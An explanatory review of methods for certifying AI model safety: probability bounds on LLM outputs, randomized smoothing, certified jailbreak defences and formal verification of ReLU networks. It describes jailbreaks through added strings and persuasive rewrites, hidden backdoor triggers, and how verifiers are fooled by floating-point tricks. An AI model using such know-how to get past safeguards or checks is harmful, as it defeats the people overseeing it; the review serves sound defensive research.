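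Any explored part of the tree gives valid bounds in this way, however the evaluator chose it. Further exploration can only move probability out of the unexplored part, so the bounds never get wider. They involve no confidence level, but they depend on the grader and the settings used to pick tokens. They cover only this prompt, so they provide no information about a hidden trigger in another one.

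Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, apply model checking, an established verification technique, to a shortened tree of a model's possible outputs. At each point they keep the most probable tokens until these reach a chosen total probability, such as 0.9, or a maximum number, such as three. They put all other tokens into a single "rest" state where the text stops. The model checker then calculates exact probabilities for this smaller tree, such as the probability that the text ever becomes biased.

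The results are exact for the shortened tree but not for the model. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, ten steps keep about 35%, so a calculated probability of zero means only that the kept answers contain no bias. The other 65% could contain any amount. To get a valid bound for the full model, the evaluator must count the rest state as unexplored.

### Bounds for real models

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) count the unexplored probability this way in *BEAVER*. Their program explores the most probable unfinished branch at each step. It stops when no unexplored branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes. They proved that no other order of exploration reaches the tolerance in fewer passes.

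Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts combined ordinary benchmark requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. In the privacy task, a violation was an answer containing a real email address from a leaked collection. In the code task, it was a line that matched a list of insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, it was text that an automatic classifier scored as toxic. They call a prompt "risky" if the model has more than a 10% probability of giving a violating answer, and "safe" otherwise. A prompt is undecided if the bounds allow either label.

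The ranges below show the lowest and highest counts among the five models, out of 300 prompts per task:

| Task | Maximum answer length | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 145–162 | 86–151 | 0–52 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 97–155 | 19–59 | 120–161 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 54–281 | 0–142 | 18–133 |

The undecided share was therefore at most 17% for privacy, 40–54% for code and 6–44% for toxicity. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes.

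The bounds are certain only if the token probabilities reported by the software are exact, and small variations in those probabilities also affected the results. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran the same verification twice on the smallest model, between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts changed category.

On toxicity, the program certified 969 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt as risky, 7.6 times as many as a method based on random sampling. On code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same results, although sampling needed about 13 times as many forward passes.

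The 7.6 figure depends on requiring the sampling method, like BEAVER, to produce bounds that hold with certainty. The method drew random answers and added up the exact probability of each different one, which is very slow when a model can phrase a toxic answer in thousands of ways. An evaluator who accepts 95% confidence can do much better by counting violations in ordinary samples. Four violations in ten answers are enough to show that more than 10% of answers violate the rule, and for Gemma-3-12B the average violating share on these prompts was at least 68%. BEAVER's advantage is that it can prove a prompt is risky with no chance of error, which a release decision may not require.

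To extend their results beyond individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated the 300 prompts as a random sample and applied the Clopper–Pearson formula. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky for every model. For toxicity, the lower limit ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. These figures apply only to deliberate attacks and don't estimate risk in ordinary use.

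### Bounds from one side

When violations are extremely rare, a search that starts with the most probable answers may never find one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, steer the search toward violations. They compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless example answers to find a direction associated with harm. Their program then explores branches that are fairly probable and close to that direction, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds.

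The total is guaranteed to be a lower bound on v(x). If the direction is a poor guide to harm, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker, but it still holds. Because the method doesn't add up acceptable answers, it can show that a prompt sometimes produces harm but never that the prompt is safe.

Nazeri and colleagues tested models with answers of up to 128 tokens and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. For a request about explosives to Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound on the probability of a violation was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ at one temperature and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a higher one. With the same budget, ordinary sampling produced about a dozen answers and no violations, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 26%.

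A lower bound of 10⁻³⁴ shows only that the failure probability is not zero, and a failure that rare is not a practical concern. The true probability could be anywhere between that bound and the upper limit from sampling. Some bounds were large enough to matter, such as the one for Llama 3.2 3B on a question about robbing a bank. It reached 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so asking the question a million times would produce at least one harmful answer on average. The search also returns the harmful answers, which developers can use to retrain the model. In the explosives tests, the grader checked only for three listed chemicals, so its results are a rough measure of harm.

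Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri's method on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 47 of the toxicity prompts as risky and Nazeri's method certified 20. The test favours BEAVER because it checks whether violations exceed 10%, and violations that common usually lie among the model's more probable answers. It does not show which program would be better at finding a one-in-a-million failure.

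### Why long answers stay unexplored

Every answer in these experiments was short. If a model gives each token in an answer a probability of 0.8, a 16-token answer has a probability of about one in 36, and a 32-token answer about one in 1,260, which is already below the tolerance of one in 1,000 that BEAVER used for code and toxicity. A 500-token answer, roughly a page of text, has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹. An evaluator who checked a trillion answers of that probability would have covered less than 10⁻³⁶ of the total probability, so the bounds would still be almost exactly 0 and 1.

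Violations can be easier to confirm than acceptable answers. If a toxic phrase counts as a violation whatever follows it, the program can stop as soon as the phrase appears and count every continuation as a violation. But an acceptable answer has to stay acceptable to the end, and a refusal can continue in a huge number of phrasings, each with a tiny probability. The bounds may therefore be too wide to certify even a model that always refuses.

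More computation reduces the number of undecided prompts, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from one in 100 to one in 10,000 raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from about 220 to about 6,100. The number of undecided prompts fell from 176 to 99 out of 300. A third were still undecided, even though answers were limited to 32 tokens.

A developer can shrink the tree by making the model less random. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.7 and allowed only the most probable tokens, the number of undecided code prompts for the same model fell from 144 to 9. When the model always picked the most probable token, each prompt had only one possible answer and none was undecided. But these results hold only for those settings, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose different ones.

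## Robustness guarantees from added noise

Adding up a model's possible answers gives a bound for one prompt, and changing a single word requires a new calculation. A guarantee for every input near a tested one needs a reason why the untested inputs must produce similar behavior. The simplest reason is an assumption that the system's output cannot change quickly as the input changes.

### A limit on how fast the output changes

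Suppose a filter gives every input a safety score and accepts inputs that score above 0.5. Suppose also that the score changes by at most K, the smoothness constant (or Lipschitz constant), for each unit of distance between two inputs. If a tested input scores c above the threshold, the filter must also accept every input less than c/K away. The distance c/K is called the certified radius. For example, if K = 2 and the input scores 0.9, then c is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.2.

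An evaluator could cover the whole input space with such certificates, but this can take a very large number of tests. If an input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, tests at a spacing of 0.1 use ten values for each number, which makes ten billion tests. Inputs can still be up to 0.16 away from the nearest test, so every test has to pass with a margin of at least 0.16K. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of tests by 1,024. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the number of tests needed to cover all such photographs at a spacing of 0.1 has more than 150,000 digits.

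The evaluator also has to know K. Tests can only establish a lower limit on it. Two inputs 0.1 apart whose scores differ by 0.3 prove that K is at least 3, but a hidden trigger between the tested inputs could make the score jump by much more. Someone with the weights can calculate an upper limit, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that such limits tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and that even bounding K near a single input is intractable for networks in general.

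### Building a smooth system out of any system

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by wrapping the system in a procedure that makes it smooth. For an image classifier, the procedure has three steps.

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Ask the classifier to label each noisy copy.
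3. Return the most common label.

The evaluator needs only black-box access, and the proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, which may even give random answers. But the guarantee covers only the wrapped system. The original classifier may still mislabel the clean image or change its answer when one pixel changes, so a developer who certifies the wrapped system and then releases the original has no guarantee.

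Suppose the classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, and an attacker alters the image by a distance r, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The certified radius follows in four steps.

1. The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it. Those of the altered image form an identical cloud whose centre is r away.
2. The evaluator knows only that A covers a share p of the first cloud. In the worst case, A covers as little of the second cloud as this allows, which happens when A covers the points that are most typical of the first cloud compared with the second. How typical a point is depends only on its position along the line between the two centres, so the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that line.
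3. Along the line, the noise is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For A to cover a share p of the first cloud, the boundary has to be σΦ⁻¹(p) from its centre. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.
4. The centre of the second cloud is r closer to the boundary, so A covers a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of it. This is more than half as long as

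r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 1.0, the share of copies labelled A could fall from 99% to 63%, but A still wins the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that an evaluator who knows only p cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier would change its answer just beyond this one.

The formula has the same form as c/K. Later work cited by Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The noise therefore gives a known smoothness constant, K = 1/σ, and the margin c is Φ⁻¹(p).

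Overlap between distributions made it hard for the evaluator to tell a safe assistant from one with a hidden trigger, because both nearly always produced the same transcripts. Here the certificate depends on overlap. The classifier receives only noisy copies, many of which could have come from either image, so the probability that it outputs a given class can't differ much between the two images. Total variation distance alone, which limits how much any probability can change between the two clouds, would give a radius of 0.66 in this example. The argument about the flat boundary raises it to 1.16.

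### What the certificate costs

The evaluator has to estimate p from a sample. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get label A, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 98.9%, and the radius falls from 1.16 to just under 1.15.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, this limit is about 3.8σ. Raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million copies, and raising it to 6σ would take about 7 billion.

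Adding more noise increases the largest radius that can be certified, but it also obscures the image. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy in the table below is the share of test images that the wrapped classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
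|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Certifying one image took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds. Labelling an image without calculating a radius took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of images. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave barely more than half of the copies with the right label. A small vote will then often produce no answer.

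These classifiers were trained on noisy images. An evaluator can apply the method to any black box, but a system that was not trained on such noise may label the noisy copies almost at random, and its certificates will then be small or missing.

The radius also depends on how one measures distance. If an attacker may change every number in the image by up to s, changing all d numbers by s in the same direction adds ds to their total. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attack therefore becomes noticeable once s is around σ/√d. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the certified limit on s as the ordinary radius divided by √d. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, the radius of 1.16 becomes 0.003, which is less than one pixel level (1/255).

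Other kinds of noise do not help much. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured distance by raising the size of each change to a power b, adding the results and taking the b-th root. They proved that for b above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/b) for a broad class of noise that is drawn independently for each number. As b grows, the distance approaches the size of the largest single change, and the rate approaches 1/√d. Normal noise is within a constant factor of the best in a family that also includes uniform noise.

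Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so the noise level σ can rise with resolution. That helps if the extra pixels mostly repeat information, but pixel values have a fixed range, so the noise eventually overwhelms them.

A certificate also does not show that the label is right or that the image is genuine. *Position* (2025), a conference paper on the security of certified models, points out that attacked inputs can receive certificates too. If a user receives an image with a certified radius of 1, the model gives the same label to any original less than 1 away. But if an attacker moved the image by 3, the model may give it a wrong label that also has a large certified radius. The user cannot distinguish these cases using the certificate alone.

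### Certificates for every small edit to a text

There is no obvious way to add normal noise to a prompt, because words are not numbers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random instead. The wrapped classifier labels many shortened copies of a text and returns the most common label. The certificate covers every text within a given edit distance of the input, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

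The proof again depends on overlap between the altered copies of the original text and those of the attacked text. Suppose the procedure deletes each word with probability u, and an attacker replaces r words. With probability uʳ, the procedure deletes all r positions where the texts differ, so what remains is the same for both. The share of copies labeled A can therefore fall by at most 1 − uʳ. If A starts with 99% of the copies, it keeps its majority as long as uʳ is above 0.51.

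With a deletion rate of 90%, this allows six replaced words. Huang and colleagues' formulas give the same limit for any mixture of the three kinds of edit. With a deletion rate of 70%, the limit is one word. A useful certificate therefore requires a classifier that can classify a text from a small part of it, such as a spam filter that can judge a 230-word email from 23 of its words.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts words also changes the rate. Huang and colleagues derived bounds that account for this. They tested the method on RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained to classify reviews, spam and unreliable news, using 1,000 copies to choose a label and 4,000 to certify it. Compared with earlier methods, accuracy without an attack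 fell by at most 2%, and the average certified radius rose by more than 50%.

They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size corresponds to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing one more edit to a 200-word text multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million.

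### Certificates that assume how attacks respond

A chat assistant's answers vary too much for a vote on their exact wording, but a grader can sort them into refusals and harmful answers. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this sorting to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. It changes a percentage of the characters in each of several copies of a prompt, collects the model's answers and returns one from whichever group is larger.

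The method exploits a weakness in jailbreaks that use an automated search to find a string of characters to add to a harmful request. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in these strings, the attacks usually failed.

The certificate relies on the assumption, based on this observation, that the attack works if fewer than k of the added characters change and always fails if k or more do. In a typical case, the attacker had added 95 of the prompt's 168 characters. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the added string. If k is 5, the attack fails on a single altered copy about 99% of the time, and a vote among ten copies almost always defeats it.

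The calculation is correct, but the SmoothLLM certificate holds only for attacks that respond to random changes in the assumed way. That assumption covers the model's behaviour on a huge number of altered prompts, and the evaluator has tested only a few of them. Huang and colleagues' AdaptDel certificate doesn't need such an assumption. It holds for every text within the certified distance, however the attacker found it and whatever the classifier does with it.

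Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it did not hold. As more characters changed, the success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially, but it did not reach zero. For one type of attack on Meta's Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore assume that after k or more changes, an attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6. They recommend voting among ten copies to block attacks at least 95% of the time.

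This is more realistic, but the fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts, while the formula requires a limit for each one. With ten copies, the formula predicts that the vote will block more than 99.99% of attacks. If one attack prompt in 20 succeeded on every altered copy and the others always failed after six changes, the average success rate would still be 5%, but the vote would block only about 95% of attacks. Adding copies would not raise that rate, because every copy of the successful prompts would get a harmful answer. An attacker who found one of those prompts could reuse it and succeed every time.

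Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes, and they warn that their curves may not apply to other models and attacks.

### Two jailbreak defences from 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim the stronger kind of certificate, which covers every change to a limited number of tokens. Their method shows the model random selections of the prompt's tokens, with the rest hidden, and decides by vote whether to refuse.

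Let ρ be the probability that a copy includes none of the changed tokens. The attacker can influence only the other copies, so the vote for refusal can fall by at most 1 − ρ and the vote for compliance can rise by at most the same amount. Refusal still wins if its original lead is more than 2(1 − ρ). The paper's proof gives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1.

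The difference invalidates most of the reported certificates. A lead cannot be larger than 1, so the correct condition can only be met if ρ is above one half. At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens. A single changed token then appears in 70% of the copies, so ρ is 0.3. The lead would have to exceed 1.4, so no prompt can be certified against even one changed token.

A simple example shows that the theorem itself is false. Suppose the model complies when it sees one particular token and refuses otherwise. It refuses every copy of the original prompt, so the theorem certifies the prompt against one change. But if the attacker puts in the token, the model complies with 70% of the copies and the vote flips.

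The table compares the median radius Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius the correct condition could allow. The last column gives accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Share of tokens shown | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
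| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Certificates can still be valid when the model sees few tokens, but at a radius of six, accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The calculation also used 100,000 copies of each prompt. The defence may still work well in practice, since it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this test result does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

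In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) randomly change copies of a prompt and then repair each copy, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. The repaired copies are easier for the model to understand than SmoothLLM's damaged ones. The model responds to every repaired copy, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse.

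Their theorem states that the vote ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)),

where N is the number of copies. For ten copies and ε = 5%, this is 88.7%. The guarantee therefore starts from a model that already refuses a single copy 88.7% of the time and concludes that a vote among ten will refuse at least 95% of the time. It certifies no distance, and it says nothing about how often the model will refuse copies of a new attack. The paper calls the bound tight, but it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and an exact calculation shows that a refusal rate of 70% per copy would be enough.

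Lin and colleagues try to justify the starting point with a Lipschitz constant. They assume that the refusal rate rises by at least L for each unit of added disruption. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how much the refusal rate can change per unit of disruption, and does not guarantee a minimum increase. Their inequality is a separate assumption that disruption makes refusals more common.

In experiments on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, the best version of the defence cut the success rate of attacks with added strings from 95.2% to zero. Attacks that disguise a request in ordinary, persuasive language still succeeded 20% of the time, or 22% when the attacker adapted to the defence. A third type, which combines several strategies, succeeded 38% of the time. For many of those prompts, the model must have refused the copies less often than the theorem requires.

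The defense reduced Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions only modestly, from 38.1% to 36.7%, whereas SmoothLLM reduced it to 19.8%. With ten copies, Llama 2 took 7.7 seconds to answer a prompt instead of 0.7. SmoothLLM typically uses up to 20 copies, and in Robey and colleagues' own tests with 20, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Whether small edits are the right threat

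An attacker who wants harmful information from a chat assistant has no reason to stay within six words of any particular prompt. They can rewrite the whole request, translate it or spread it over several messages. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, 8.6% of attacks with added strings got past SmoothLLM, but 52% of attacks that used persuasive language did.

Small edits can also change the correct label. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" differ by one word, so a certificate that a classifier gives both the same label guarantees that one label is wrong. Huang and colleagues accept that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity in meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers systems that handle both images and text, also acknowledges that its certificates cannot capture every possible perturbation strategy.

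Small edits matter for some systems. A spammer wants to change a message just enough to get past a filter while keeping the sales pitch, and a malware author has to keep the program working. A certificate rules out every attack within the certified distance, including ones nobody has invented yet. An attacker can still make larger changes, but these may take more effort or spoil the message.

Certification can also serve as one layer of protection for a chat assistant. A valid certificate for a known harmful request would guarantee that no added string below a certain length could make the assistant comply. An attacker could then no longer find a short string that works through automated search, but could still look for longer ones or rewrite the request. The strings in the SmoothLLM experiments averaged about 95 characters, so the certificate would need a large radius to cover them.

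A more ambitious reply is to use noise that changes a request's wording but keeps its meaning, such as random paraphrases. Robey and colleagues suggested this as future work, and the repair step in Lin and colleagues' defence already does something similar. Certifying this approach would require a lower limit on how much the paraphrases of two differently worded requests overlap. A formula gives that limit for Gaussian noise and deleted words, but for paraphrases written by a language model, the limit depends on how that model behaves on every possible request, and that behaviour would itself need a guarantee.

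## How a property is proved from a network's weights

An evaluator with white-box access can prove that a network has a property for every input in a region. The weights define the network as a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps, so the evaluator can calculate what each step does to a whole range of inputs at once. The proof applies to the original network and has no sampling error, whereas a smoothing certificate covers only the wrapped system and has a small chance of being false.

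A proof that a network is safe across a region of inputs must rule out even the rarest failures. If the region contains a hidden trigger that causes a violation, no valid proof exists, even if the trigger would never turn up in a trillion random tests.

### The question and the possible answers

Verifying a network means determining whether its output satisfies the specification for every input in a stated region. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers usually search for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that violates the property. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it. The verifier may also return "unknown".

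A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the opposite case, a program that searches for counterexamples and declares the property true whenever the search fails. Such a program accepts every true property but also some false ones.

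The region can be much larger than the neighbourhood of one input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One property required the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft was at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the drone was flying at 1,145 feet per second or more.

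### Three ways to bound a small network

Most work on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units make a network small enough to verify by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1 and the property to prove is f ≤ 2.5. Testing the four corners of this region gives outputs of 0, 0, 2 and 2, but doesn't show whether the property holds at the points between them. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ be the two sums.

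The cheapest method, interval bounds, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network.

1. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU turns this range into 0 to 2 for each unit.
3. The sum f therefore lies between 0 and 4.

The limit of 4 is valid but above 2.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The method loses precision because it treats a and b as independent, even though a reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and b reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1.

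This error grows quickly as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more precise bounds with intervals in parts of several networks to split the calculation between two processors. The final bounds hardly changed with two layers of 256 units, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. All the bounds remained sound, but one that is off by 792 is unlikely to be tight enough to prove a property.

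Linear bounds keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a widely used version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. ReLU bends at zero, so no single straight line describes it, but a line can lie above it throughout a known range. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

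ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the small network, the calculation has four steps.

1. The interval method gives l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1 and ReLU(b) ≤ b/2 + 1.
2. Adding these gives f ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2.
3. Because a + b = 2x₁, the x₂ terms cancel and f ≤ x₁ + 2.
4. The largest possible x₁ is 1, so f ≤ 3.

This bound is lower than 4 but still above 2.5. In a larger network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the input. When a unit has a negative weight in the formula, an upper bound on the output needs a line below ReLU instead of above it, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound. Adjusting them would not help here because both units have positive weights.

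Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound makes them complete by splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, usually on the sign of a ReLU's input.

1. Suppose a is negative. The first unit then outputs 0, so f = ReLU(b), which is at most 2. This case is finished.
2. Suppose a is zero or positive. The first unit then outputs a, and the linear bound is f ≤ a + b/2 + 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this equals 3, so the verifier has to split again, on the sign of b.
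3. If b is negative, f = a, which is at most 2.
4. If b is zero or positive, f = a + b = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

Every input belongs to one of the three finished cases, so f never exceeds 2, which proves the property. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, so 2 is the maximum. If the property had been f ≤ 1.5, the same input would have been a counterexample.

Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. Branch-and-bound therefore always finishes in principle, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

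Good bounds make most of the splits unnecessary. In the example, the case with a negative a needed no split on b. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, first tries to repair violated ReLU constraints one at a time and splits only when the repairs keep failing. They found that it could ignore many of the units. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and can compute bounds for hundreds of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

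### Whether hard cases are unavoidable

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. This problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once. It is NP-complete because a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

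The proof shows that a network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

1. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. "Not C" becomes 1 − C.
3. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)). This equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise.
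4. The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses, it reaches m only if all of them are true.

A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches m has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem.

The network's inputs could also be fractions, which have no meaning in the formula. Katz and colleagues add units to exclude fractions, but their constraint on the units' output fails because an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0, which the constraint allows. The theorem still holds if every input x must instead satisfy x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, because between 0 and 1 this equation is true only at 0 and 1.

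If P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network. Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question, though Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It also doesn't rule out fast incomplete methods. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

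NP-completeness also doesn't show that complete verification takes exponential time. The usual argument for that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Because the encoding above needs only about one ReLU for each variable and clause, the hypothesis would have implied that verification time grows exponentially with the number of units. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved it by giving an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI published a similar result.

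The refutation removes the argument but does not provide a faster verifier. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) stresses that consequences of the hypothesis may still be true, and that the new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears. Even for 3-SAT there is no practical gain, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

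Cryptography provides a different reason to expect hard cases. In two kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors are undetectable even to someone who reads the weights. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could prove that the honest versions of these networks have no such backdoor. Because it is sound, it would never prove this for a backdoored network, so its answers would make the backdoors detectable, which is a contradiction. A fast, sound verifier must therefore nearly always return "unknown" for the honest networks as well. This argument depends on the same cryptographic assumptions as the backdoors, but it applies to networks drawn at random rather than to specially constructed worst cases.

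### What a proof still assumes

Even a correct proof covers only the property in the specification. The ACAS Xu property limits the score for "clear of conflict", but the network's advice depends on how several scores compare. Limiting one score therefore does not determine which advice the aircraft receives, let alone whether following it would avoid a collision.

The proof also has to describe the arithmetic that the deployed system performs. Most proofs treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them in floating-point formats with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, a common 32-bit format, because that format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The order of operations can also change the result, and parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order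 from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision of arithmetic. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly. In 2025 they knew of no verifier that was practically sound when the order of operations varied at random. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find false results from two verifiers.

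How much this matters depends on where the weights came from. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that calculates a smoothness constant from the weights and uses it to decide whether the winning class leads by enough. The certifier does its own calculations in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it. Murray searched for nearby images that the running network would classify differently.

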